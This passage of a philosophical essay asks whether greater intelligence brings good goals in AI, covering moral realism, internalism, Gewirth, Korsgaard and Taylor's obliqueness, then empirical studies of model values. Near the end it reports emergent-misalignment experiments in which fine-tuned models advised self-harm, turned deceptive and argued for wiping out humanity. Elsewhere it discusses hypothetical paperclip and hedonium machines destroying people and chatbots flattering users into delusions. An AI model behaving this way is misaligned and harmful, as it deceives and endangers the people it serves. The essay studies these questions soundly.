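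Xu also takes up Mahi Hardalupas's idea of partial moral agency. Hardalupas gives four conditions for full moral agency: moral rules apply to the agent's actions, it acts according to moral rules, it could follow different rules, and it is moved by a belief that an action or rule is moral. She thinks current machines can meet some of these conditions, especially the first three. The paperclip maker does not meet the fourth.

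Xu explains why artificial agency is partial by using a distinction from Reformed theology, the branch of Protestantism that descends from John Calvin and others. An archetype is an original pattern, and an ectype is a copy. The Dutch theologian Herman Bavinck described God as the archetype and human beings as the ectype, and Xu adds that computers are an ectype of human beings. Xu argues that because God gives human beings a share in morality by creating them, and they imitate God when they create, they pass some of their own morality on to their machines. But unlike God, they can't create out of nothing, so they can't pass on full moral agency.

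Xu explains how a machine could reflect its makers' values, but is less successful in showing that the machine's moral agency must be partial. Xu insists that humans have full moral agency even though they are copies of God, so being a copy does not by itself make an agent's morality partial. The conclusion depends on the limits of human creativity. People can't create from nothing, but that is a fact about their materials and doesn't settle whether they could make a full moral agent out of silicon.

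Xu concludes that human beings are always responsible for what their machines do. He is replying to Andreas Matthias, who argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because nobody controls them well enough to be responsible for all their actions. Suppose the paperclip maker's designers tested it carefully for years, and it then found the river by a method nobody could have foreseen. Having made it doesn't show that they knew or controlled enough to deserve blame, though they would deserve it if they had ignored a warning. Xu deliberately leaves superintelligence aside and applies the theory mainly to machines that help with pastoral care, for example by sending people daily Bible verses. Human responsibility is much easier to trace in such cases.

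If machines receive their makers' values, a Christian who believes that human nature is fallen might infer that AI inherits this fallenness. This is plausible in one sense, since a company that cares only about profit may build a machine that ignores people's safety, and a model trained on human writing will be exposed to a great deal of cruelty and deceit. But theologians have usually understood original sin in ways that don't apply to machines. Haratine reports that Augustine thought parents transmit it to their children through sexual reproduction, and that Aquinas thought people acquire it by belonging to Adam's race. The idea of structural sin, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as sin embedded in the structures of social systems, fits better because a machine could be part of such a structure without being a sinner.

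Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica humanitas* states that AI is not morally neutral. This does not imply that a machine has a good or evil will, because a thing can favour some people over others without having a will. For example, a city that puts armrests in the middle of its park benches stops homeless people from sleeping on them. The benches are not morally neutral, but the city council is responsible for their design.

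## Whether greater intelligence would bring better goals

The paperclip maker may poison a river because it can't respond to moral reasons. Perhaps a more intelligent version could respond to them, and would stop. If every sufficiently intelligent machine did so, claim D would be true of the most intelligent agents, because their intelligence would make their inclinations good. The orthogonality thesis would then be false.

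The best-known argument for this conclusion has four premises:

1. There are moral facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would learn these facts.
3. Any agent that learned them would have a motive to act on them.
4. That motive would prevail over the agent's other goals.

If all four claims are true, a sufficiently intelligent agent would act morally. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls a similar combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021).

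### Whether there are moral facts to learn

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, Bentham's Bulldog (2023) defends the argument and puts the odds of moral realism at about 85%. The author then adds a wager, reasoning that if realism is false, nothing matters, so it wouldn't be bad if everyone died, and we may as well act as if realism were true. The author gives this wager a 50% chance of being sound, which leaves a 7.5% chance (0.15 × 0.5) that realism is false and the wager also fails, and concludes that realism has a 92.5% chance of being true. This is a mistake because a wager can be a reason to plan for a possibility but can't make it more likely, so the figure should stay at 85%.

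Specialists are more divided. According to Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), 65.35% of the metaethicists in a 2020 survey of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41.18% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that supports the third premise. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

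Even if there are moral facts, they may not be the ones we expect, so a machine with perfectly moral goals could be as dangerous to us as the paperclip maker. Häggström recalls that Bostrom considered the possibility that pleasure is the only good thing and more of it is always better. A superintelligent machine that acted on this view would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are nowhere near that arrangement, so the machine would dismantle us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine converts almost everything else and leaves us the Milky Way.

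### Whether intelligence would reveal them

Bentham's Bulldog thinks a superintelligence would learn the moral facts because its intelligence would be general. To take over the world, it would have to know calculus and understand why nobody can be a married bachelor. A mind that can discover these facts, which aren't about physical objects, could presumably discover moral facts too. We wouldn't expect a superintelligence to deny evolution while reasoning brilliantly about everything else, though we can imagine such a mind. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people evolved to have children, and they still worked out that it is irrational to disregard pain on future Tuesdays.

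One weakness of the comparison with calculus is that denying a theorem eventually leads to contradiction, whereas counting sand all day doesn't. One commenter on the essay compared the space of possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a set of beliefs that fit together perfectly. Reasoning moves a thinker along a strand towards one of these centres, but nothing marks any of them as the true one. On this view, a sand counter that reasoned well would become more consistent but would keep counting sand.

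The author replied that reasoning not only makes our beliefs coherent but also lets us grasp new truths. That may be right, but then the machine needs moral insight as well as skill at planning, and intelligence in Bostrom's sense includes only skill at planning. Parfit's example doesn't support the essay's argument here either, since more information wouldn't have cured the man he describes.

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues more cautiously that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral, because intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and moral beliefs constrain goals. But the relationship between intelligence and good goals can be much weaker than the relationship at each step. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between intelligence and true beliefs in general, between true beliefs in general and true moral beliefs,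 and between true moral beliefs and good goals. If each factor directly affects only the next, the correlation between intelligence and good goals is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22.

### Whether moral knowledge would move the machine

Even if the sand counter learned that flooding the village would be wrong, it might still flood it. Dung warns against confusing an ability with a goal. A superintelligence might answer moral questions better than anyone ever has without caring about what it ought to do.

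Moral internalists think that sincere moral judgements always motivate, which seems to rule out an agent that understands morality but isn't moved by it. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what learning will do to a mind. Philosophers often discuss amoralists, who understand morality very well but feel no pull to act on it. An example would be an ethics professor who explains flawlessly why stealing is wrong and then steals a colleague's laptop without any unease. Internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, and deny only that she sincerely judges stealing to be wrong. Perhaps by "wrong" she just means "what other people call wrong".

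A machine could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalists would conclude that it had not made a sincere moral judgement, but that would not make the machine any less dangerous.

This reply shows that the word "learn" is ambiguous. If learning the moral facts means being able to state and apply them, a very intelligent machine probably would learn them, but internalism doesn't imply that the facts would motivate it. If learning them means making sincere moral judgements, internalism does imply some motive, but intelligence may not be enough to produce such judgements, since the professor was very intelligent and didn't make them. The argument works only if a single meaning of "learn" makes both premises true.

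A realist could answer that the professor lacks some knowledge, much as a doctor who has never felt pain lacks some knowledge of it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that a machine set on making paperclips would, once it had felt pleasure, see that pleasure was more worth pursuing than paperclips. This argument requires that the machine can feel pleasure and that valuing its own pleasure would lead it to value ours. For the second step, Bentham's Bulldog relies on Parfit's argument that the distinction between oneself and others is arbitrary, and admits that it is controversial.

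### Whether the moral motive would win

Internalism implies that a machine with a sincere moral conviction has some motive to act on it, but the argument that greater intelligence would bring better goals needs that motive to outweigh the machine's other motives. Suppose a paperclip maker has to get rid of acid and can either put it in tanks or dump it in a river, which would poison forty people. The machine becomes sincerely convinced that poisoning people is wrong, and this conviction counts for a hundredth of a paperclip per person, so sparing all forty is worth 0.4 of a paperclip to it. It will always use the tanks when both options yield the same number of paperclips, but it will still use the river to gain one extra paperclip. Internalism alone guarantees no more than this weak reluctance.

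A stronger motive would protect more people, but greater ability could work against it. If the machine won't poison the forty people for fewer than 40,000 extra paperclips, they are safe only until it finds a way of using the river that yields at least that many. A more capable machine is more likely to find one, but it is also more likely to find a method that harms nobody and yields just as many paperclips, so the net effect depends on which methods exist.

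Many internalists make weaker claims about motivation. Dung describes conditional internalism, on which moral judgements motivate only agents who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet that condition. Many internalists also think that other motives can outweigh the moral one.

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis appeal to full rationality. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* mentions the view that an ideally rational agent has a decisive reason not to adopt a goal it judges wrong. But the paper relies on the weaker view that judging a goal wrong produces some motivation against adopting it, and it grants that this doesn't guarantee that even perfectly rational agents will be moral.

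Bentham's Bulldog argues that clever people often behave badly through weakness of will, which a fully rational machine wouldn't have. But a machine that acts immorally because it wants something else more isn't weak-willed, since it is doing what it most wants to do. It is irrational only if rationality requires an agent to put morality first, and an agent can plan well without doing so.

The essay's conclusion is modest. It gives the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds and still puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8%. Even odds are reasonable for someone who finds every premise quite likely. Someone who is 85% confident in each of the four premises, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only 0.85⁴, or about 52%, confident in all four.

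### Whether the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis also have trouble with ambiguous words. Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises but think that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. People expect to lose control because the machine would have general intelligence, but the second premise is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which doesn't include the ability to question goals. If they are right, both premises can be true without supporting the conclusion that AI threatens human survival.

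Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People who worry about AI expect such a machine to think of robbing a bank so that it can bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They consider it arbitrary to allow the first kind of thought but not the second.

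Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could consider whether some things matter more than Go, but it might not conclude that they do. Greater intelligence can make a mind less likely to accept a claim it considers, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine that cares only about winning at Go, he argues, "better" means "leads to more wins", so it would reject as false the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

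This answer assumes that nothing is better in any other sense, which moral realists deny. Häggström admits that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence could have a stable final goal of any kind, and the Moral Realism Tall Order would undermine that assumption.

If the Tall Order is false, his account of how a machine would reflect on its goals is persuasive. Suppose someone asks the paperclip maker whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would nearly always lead to fewer, so it refuses. It would switch if a more powerful machine offered to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips in return and threatened to destroy every paperclip it found otherwise, because adopting the new goal would then lead to more paperclips.

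People do seem to revise their final goals without such threats. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is hard to believe of a prisoner who starves himself to death for a political cause. Dung also suggests that machines may differ from us, which is easier to defend.

Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, and general intelligence to an army's general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general can give up battles without asking whether the war is just. The same flexibility would make a machine very hard to control, even if it never doubted its final goal. "Intelligence" can therefore have the same meaning throughout the argument for existential risk. Müller and Cannon still have a point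 about likelihood, because a machine that can question every smaller task might also question its final goal.

### Whether acting already commits an agent to morality

Some philosophers think a machine wouldn't need to discover moral facts, because it would commit itself to morality just by acting. Alan Gewirth defended a view of this kind. His Principle of Generic Consistency, as *Safety without alignment* (2023) quotes it, begins "Act in accord with the generic rights of your recipients". It requires agents to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. Gewirth's argument runs roughly as follows:

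1. I act for purposes that I regard as good.
2. I can't achieve my purposes without some freedom and well-being.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must claim a right to them.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So I must accept that all other agents with purposes have it too.

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes the principle as a kind of improved golden rule. According to *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), Gewirth thought the last step, from "I" to all agents, was purely logical. *Safety without alignment* reports that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalized the argument in 2019 so that a computer could check it. Such a check can show that the conclusion follows from the premises as the researchers wrote them, but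 not that the premises are true.

The weakest step is from needing something to claiming a right to it. The sand counter needs electricity, so it has good reason to guard its power supply. It can consistently accept that every other agent has good reason to guard its own. A chess player can likewise accept that her opponent has good reason to try to win, without feeling obliged to let him. To claim a right, the sand counter would have to think that others *ought* to leave its power supply alone. It doesn't need to think this if it can predict what they will do and take precautions.

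Even a machine that accepted Gewirth's principle would need some disposition to act on it. *Safety without alignment* holds that the principle is binding on any artificial general intelligence but, for safety, also proposes confining the machine to an environment where the only outside tools it may use are theorem provers.

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) gives a more Kantian argument. Whether a reason is valid doesn't depend on who has it, so an agent must be able to believe that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way. Suppose a machine lies to its suppliers to get cheap acid. If every machine with the same reason lied, the suppliers would stop believing any of them, and the plan would fail. The paper derives other duties similarly, including respect for other agents' autonomy. It concludes that all truly free actions are ethical and that the rest are mere behaviour.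 By this standard, the paperclip maker isn't autonomous, but that wouldn't stop it from poisoning the people downstream.

Christine Korsgaard reaches a similar conclusion through constitutivism, the view that some norms are built into action itself. Someone who moves chess pieces around but has no interest in checkmate isn't playing chess. Korsgaard thinks that action also has a built-in task, to make oneself into a unified agent, and that this requires acting on principles like Kant's moral law. On her view, a wicked person is bad at being an agent, much as someone who keeps losing her queen is bad at chess.

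Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objected that we can still ask why anyone should be an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", much like an agent but without whatever aim agency requires. *New Shmagency Worries* explains the objection by comparing chess with another game, shmess. Someone deciding which to play seems to need a reason to choose chess, and the rules of chess can't provide one.

Some constitutivists reply that nobody can opt out of agency, since asking whether to be an agent is itself something agents do. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) agrees that philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection, but argues that both sides have misunderstood where the norms of agency get their authority. The reply about opting out works best for a thin kind of agency, such as having aims and asking questions, which the sand counter can have without any moral commitments. Morality might follow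 from a richer kind of agency, but a machine could do without that kind.

Enoch and his critics disagree about whether a shmagent has any reason to be moral. The orthogonality thesis requires only that a shmagent could exist. Even if only moral beings count as agents, engineers might still build a superintelligent shmagent that makes paperclips, and it would be just as dangerous as if it were called an agent.

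### Views between independence and convergence

Intelligence might also influence goals without determining them. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's final goal as a point that moves while the agent reflects. The point could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. Between these extremes, there might be a limited number of places where it could settle, each attracting goals that start nearby. Engineers would then have to give a machine an initial goal close enough to a good one.

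#### Entangled learning

In a 2020 passage that Dung quotes, the philosopher Peter Railton suggested that moral learning may be entangled with other learning. Perhaps an agent can't become fully sensitive to what bears on the truth without also becoming sensitive to what bears on right and wrong. If so, it would be hard to remove moral sensitivity from a highly intelligent machine without damaging its other abilities. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths.

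Dung replies that Railton's suggestion again concerns abilities, not goals. A con man, for example, needs to know what frightens and comforts people, and he uses that knowledge to rob them. Dung also mentions psychopaths as possible examples of people who understand morality but don't care about it, though they could support either side. Railton's suggestion is a stronger challenge to the claim that intelligence and goals vary independently if learning about right and wrong also shapes what an agent wants. Experiments would have to test whether it does.

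Dung says that a critic who wants to undermine the orthogonality thesis must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or acquire some ability. He sees little sign of such a need in current methods, because engineers can train a system to maximize almost any reward, even a badly chosen game score that the system can raise by moving in circles. He leaves open whether training on such varied rewards could also produce the very broad abilities of a superintelligence.

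In a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, Jessica Taylor offers a possible example of what Dung asks for. A program rewarded only for beating the video game Minecraft fails in practice, but it is much more likely to win if engineers reward it for exploring and collecting resources. Programs with some goals therefore learn better than programs with others. But the goals that help in Minecraft are curiosity and acquisitiveness, and a machine with those goals could be a serious danger to people whose resources it wanted.

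#### Obliqueness

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. One of her arguments is that a goal depends on some picture of what exists, and intelligent agents replace their pictures with better ones. Suppose someone in 1700 had built a machine to remove phlogiston from London. Some chemists then thought burning things released this substance. When the machine learned that phlogiston did not exist, it would have to give up its goal or replace it with a similar one, such as preventing fires. Taylor doubts there is a satisfactory general way to translate old goals into new concepts.

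Taylor also expects intelligence to make preferences more consistent. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader can sell it three swaps in a row, after which it has its original drink and three pence less. A cleverer agent would probably notice this and change its preferences, although it could change them in several ways.

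Another of Taylor's arguments is that an agent's choices don't reveal where its beliefs end and its values begin. Suppose a sand counter thinks that a storm has a probability of 1/2. If an action has utility *a* in a storm and *b* in fine weather, its expected utility is (a + b)/2. A second sand counter thinks the probability is 2/3 but gives outcomes in a storm only half as much weight. For this machine, the expected utility is

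(2/3) × (a/2) + (1/3) × b = (a + b)/3

The second machine's figure is always two-thirds of the first's, so the two rank all actions in the same order. Taylor infers that if beliefs depend on intelligence, values probably do too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, and she is right to, because an agent might contain one part that changes with evidence and another that doesn't, even if nobody could separate them by watching its choices.

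Taylor guesses that values and intelligence are about three degrees from lining up, though she admits it is unclear what this number measures. The commenter Wei Dai asked what practical difference her view makes. If superintelligent machines could end up with different values and only some of these are the right ones, people still have to work on giving machines the right ones.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further than Taylor. It accepts that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but argues that we can't assume a goal as simple as making paperclips would survive open-ended reflection.

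#### Knowledge and values selected together

In August 2026, Francis Heylighen argued in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that knowledge and values evolved together. A bat uses echolocation both to locate things and to distinguish insects it wants to catch from obstacles it wants to avoid. On this account, what animals value affects what they notice, so they don't first form a neutral picture of the world and then evaluate it.

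Heylighen thinks something similar happens in language models, which absorb ordinary moral values along with facts because most of the writers they learn from share those values. He says there is zero probability that a model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production will suggest using human flesh as a raw material. That is too confident, because a model that can continue a blackmailer's letter could also continue a horror story about a paperclip factory. His argument is more plausible as an account of how models answer ordinary requests.

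Values that develop alongside knowledge need not be good ones. Heylighen himself says natural selection promotes selfishness. He thinks people select AI for usefulness instead, which makes it submissive and inclined to flatter, and he blames this flattery for cases in which chatbots encouraged users' delusions. Either way, the values depend on what the process selects for. A gang that selected models for success at fraud would get different values, and those would be just as closely tied to knowledge.

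#### What each argument threatens

The arguments threaten different readings of the orthogonality thesis. The table uses the earlier names for these readings: "possible", "buildable", "no harder" and "uncorrelated".

| Argument | Readings it threatens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism, if the moral motive always wins | All four | No highly intelligent agent could keep an immoral goal |
| Moral realism, if the moral motive can lose | No harder, uncorrelated | An immoral goal would have to overcome an opposing motive |
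| Gewirth and Korsgaard | Possible and buildable, for agents in their sense only | A capable machine might not be such an agent |
| Railton | No harder, uncorrelated | Removing moral sensitivity could damage other abilities |
| *The Obliqueness Thesis* | No harder, uncorrelated, and possible for some goals | Some goals may not survive better concepts |
| *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* | Uncorrelated, and possible for agents with one rigid goal | Values help an agent work out what is relevant |

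The claim about rigid goals depends on the frame problem, and a machine that learns shortcuts may avoid that problem.

### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people seem to expect intelligent machines to be good. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) tested this in nine studies with nearly 4,000 participants in Britain. In the five main studies, people read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some studies described the agent as high or low in intelligence. In others, the agent went from very low to superhuman intelligence, OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning and Tom by taking a pill.

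From Study 2a on, participants read that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals. Myers and Everett also separated moral competence, such as understanding moral norms, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help others.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Effect on expected morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 695 | High or low intelligence | ηp² = 0.11 |
| 1b | 739 | Before and after a breakthrough | Rise was 0.89 points larger for OmegaAI than for Tom |
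| 2a | 353 | High or low intelligence | Competence: ηp² = 0.50; motivation: ηp² = 0.16 |
| 2b | 362 | Before and after a breakthrough | Motivation: d = 1.07 for OmegaAI, 0.56 for Tom |
| 3 | 365 | Direct ratings of the expected change | Competence: d = 1.25 for both; motivation: d = 0.92 for OmegaAI, 0.89 for Tom |

Partial eta squared (ηp²) is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, after setting aside what other factors explain. Cohen's d expresses an effect in standard deviations. Study 1b used a seven-point scale. Some participants in Studies 1a and 1b read about the agent's morality instead of its intelligence. Its morality was high or low in Study 1a and rose sharply from a low level in Study 1b.

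The results for competence are unsurprising, since a cleverer agent should be better at understanding moral norms. But participants also expected agents that were better at achieving their goals to have kinder goals, which is more striking. The motivation score included a question about how fair and unbiased the agent was, and some participants may have regarded that partly as a skill.

These studies are evidence only about people's intuitions, and as Myers and Everett point out, the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks. But the results give reason to distrust the feeling that a brilliant machine would surely see why it should be good, because people have much the same feeling about Tom after he takes a pill.

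Participants expected better motives, but in Study 3 they thought the breakthrough would make OmegaAI more dangerous (d = 0.46) as well as more trustworthy (d = 0.78).

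## What trained AI models show about capability and values

Participants in Myers and Everett's studies expected a more intelligent machine to have better motives. Researchers can partly test that expectation by comparing the choices of trained AI models, which differ widely in ability.

One highly capable model with bad values would prove that the combination is possible, but even a hundred capable models with good values would not prove it impossible, because a few companies with similar aims trained most of them on much the same text. This evidence therefore bears mainly on the "uncorrelated" reading of the orthogonality thesis, which is about the systems people actually make.

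Values are also hard to measure. A language model is first trained to predict text, so it can describe a kind person's priorities without sharing them. A model's actions when it controls a computer are better evidence of its inclinations than its survey answers, but many studies rely on surveys because researchers can repeat them thousands of times.

### Whether models have stable preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made language models choose between pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single utility function could account for the choices. It can do so only if the choices are consistent, unlike a preference for tea over coffee, coffee over milk and milk over tea. They found that the choices were largely consistent, and more so in larger models. AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* presents this as a challenge to the view that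 a model's answers merely reflect biases in its training data.

If the finding holds, large models fit the stronger version of claim B, because they prefer some outcomes to others. It doesn't show that every agent must have such preferences. It also doesn't support claim D, because preferences can be coherent without being good, as the sand counter's would be.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test of coherence. They test whether a model's preference for an option holds when that option improves. For example, a model that would rather see a country relax its press censorship than see a new museum open should also prefer a complete end to censorship to the museum. The researchers took 100 statements from Mazeika's set and arranged seven versions of each from worst to best. They then had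 models choose between each version and the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passes against one of those 30 statements if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

The table shows how often three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed, with and without the chance to reason before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
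| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle one. Even with reasoning, the largest model scored slightly below Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model that passed 60.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%. The average over 16 set-ups was 59.5%.

The test is strict because one small dip anywhere along the seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps independently had a 92% chance of going the right way, only about 61% (0.92⁶) of the comparisons would pass. An average score of 59.5% is therefore compatible with preferences that mostly point in the right direction. When the models compared two versions directly, they identified the better one 97.3% of the time.

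Both studies are evidence that models have inclinations. Their findings differ on whether larger models have more orderly inclinations, and the newer study is a good reason to doubt that they do. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models by size is hard to interpret, because developers often train small models to copy larger ones. They also found that models were least coherent on religion and personal freedom and most coherent on protecting life and species. People disagree more about religion and personal freedom, so the models may have absorbed those disagreements from what people write.

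### Whether capable models share the same values

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put survey questions to 106 language models, 150,000 times each. They scored the answers on ten values, such as benevolence, power and security, and compared the scores with those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. In the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, later models' answers clustered more tightly than those of earlier models. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any country did.

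We would expect this pattern if greater intelligence drew minds towards the same goals. It is weaker evidence for D, because the values the models cluster around aren't especially virtuous. Most of the leading models came closest to a type of person that Zhang and colleagues call the Dynamic Challenger, who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. About one person in ten fits this description.

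The paper's results are also mixed. Its measure of how much a model's answers vary rises slightly across three GPT releases, from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5. Answers from the leading closed models vary more on average (0.159) than answers from the mostly smaller open ones (0.110). The two highest figures, 0.453 and 0.480, belong to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are among the most capable models in the table. Much of the drop in variation within the GPT family may have happened between GPT-2, a 2019 text predictor with no training as an assistant, and the first chatbots.

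Zhang and colleagues attribute the convergence to training text and to the methods developers use to make models behave well. Some direct evidence comes from their comparison of raw models with versions trained to follow instructions. The extra training made the answers more uniform, but it moved Qwen models almost directly towards the human average and early Llama models in a very different direction. A raw model and its trained version are the same size and know much the same things, so the shift probably reflects what the developers rewarded.

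#### Ten models and 3,000 dilemmas

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found even closer agreement between models. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit, on topics such as careers, money and marriage, into multiple-choice questions in which each option expressed a different value. Five American and five Chinese models favoured almost exactly the same values, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Among 47 people who answered some of the same questions, correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

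This contrast is partly due to sample size. Each person answered about 107 questions, whereas most of the models answered 15,000 in five wordings, so chance affected the people's results far more. Two of the ten models also wrote the options. Some kinds of option may have been better advice, since the people's average choices matched the models' at 0.99.

The study found agreement among capable models but didn't test whether capability caused it. All ten were leading models when the researchers chose them, so we can't tell whether less capable models would have chosen differently. A moral realist could argue that capable minds ought to agree if they can all recognise good advice, but models trained on similar material could also agree on many answers, including some wrong ones.

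The same study compared the values that models and people report in a questionnaire with the values their choices express. The correlation was only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Squaring these figures shows that reported values account for about 10% of the variation in models' choices and 17% in people's. For example, a model that rates security as unimportant may still advise a nervous saver to keep her money in the bank.

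A second experiment compared knowing about a value with acting on it. Four models picked the action that best expressed a named value 88.7% of the time, but they did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who held that value. Huang and colleagues conclude that understanding a value doesn't guarantee acting on it, which is similar to Dung's argument that moral ability is not a moral goal. The study tested even "enacted" values with multiple-choice questions, so the gap between what a model says and what it does with real tools could be wider.

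### Emergent misalignment

If models have similar values because they were trained in similar ways, then training equally capable models differently should give them different values. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes and then asked them questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

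According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code presented as educational. The second control shows that the code's apparent purpose mattered, not just its flaws.

Domingues and colleagues ran a broader version of the experiment on eight openly available models, with thirteen sets of training examples. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject of the training. If a model behaved badly in a share r of its answers before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score is

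Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, because the model has moved halfway from its starting point to behaving badly every time. The table gives averages over the thirteen sets for five of the models. "Ability" combines tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following.

| Model | All bad behaviour (Δ) | Deception (Δ) | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 points |
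| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 points |

Models trained on the same questions with good answers scored near zero, so the bad answers caused the change. Llama-3.3-70B behaved much worse after fine-tuning, but its ability score fell by less than two points. However, it gave confused or rambling answers more often, so the fine-tuning did some harm to its other skills.

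Llama has nearly the same intelligence before and after fine-tuning but different moral tendencies. This counts against D as a strict rule and supports claim A over the range of goals researchers have tried. That range is narrow because the experiments covered vices that people have often written about, and none trained a model to care only about something like sand.

A defender of D could reply that intelligence settles an agent's moral tendency only above some level that these models haven't reached. The experiment gives this reply a little support. Model size had no clear relation to how easily a model went bad, but the two newest models were the most resistant. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, though this may be because the fine-tuning method had less effect on its unusual design.

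Training on insecure code, the original method in Betley's study, produced misalignment less reliably than its reputation suggests. On the study's eight questions, the eight models averaged 0% misaligned answers after training on insecure code, compared with 18% after training on incorrect financial advice. The models trained on insecure code did become more discriminatory, but the eight questions did not detect this.

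#### Whether the bad behaviour has one source

Training a model to give bad financial advice can also make it behave badly in other areas. This suggests that models have something like a general moral tendency, because the training would not affect a model's other habits if each were stored separately.

A popular explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens the villainous ones. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning four open models on bad examples amplified internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. By adjusting single features directly, they made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. When they traced the features back to a million web documents,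 they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) likens such features to switches that operate early and set the course of the whole answer.

This picture helps explain why narrow training has broad effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports an argument by Anna Soligo and colleagues that models learn general badness more easily than badness confined to one subject. A model that gives bad advice only about money also has to learn not to give it on other subjects.

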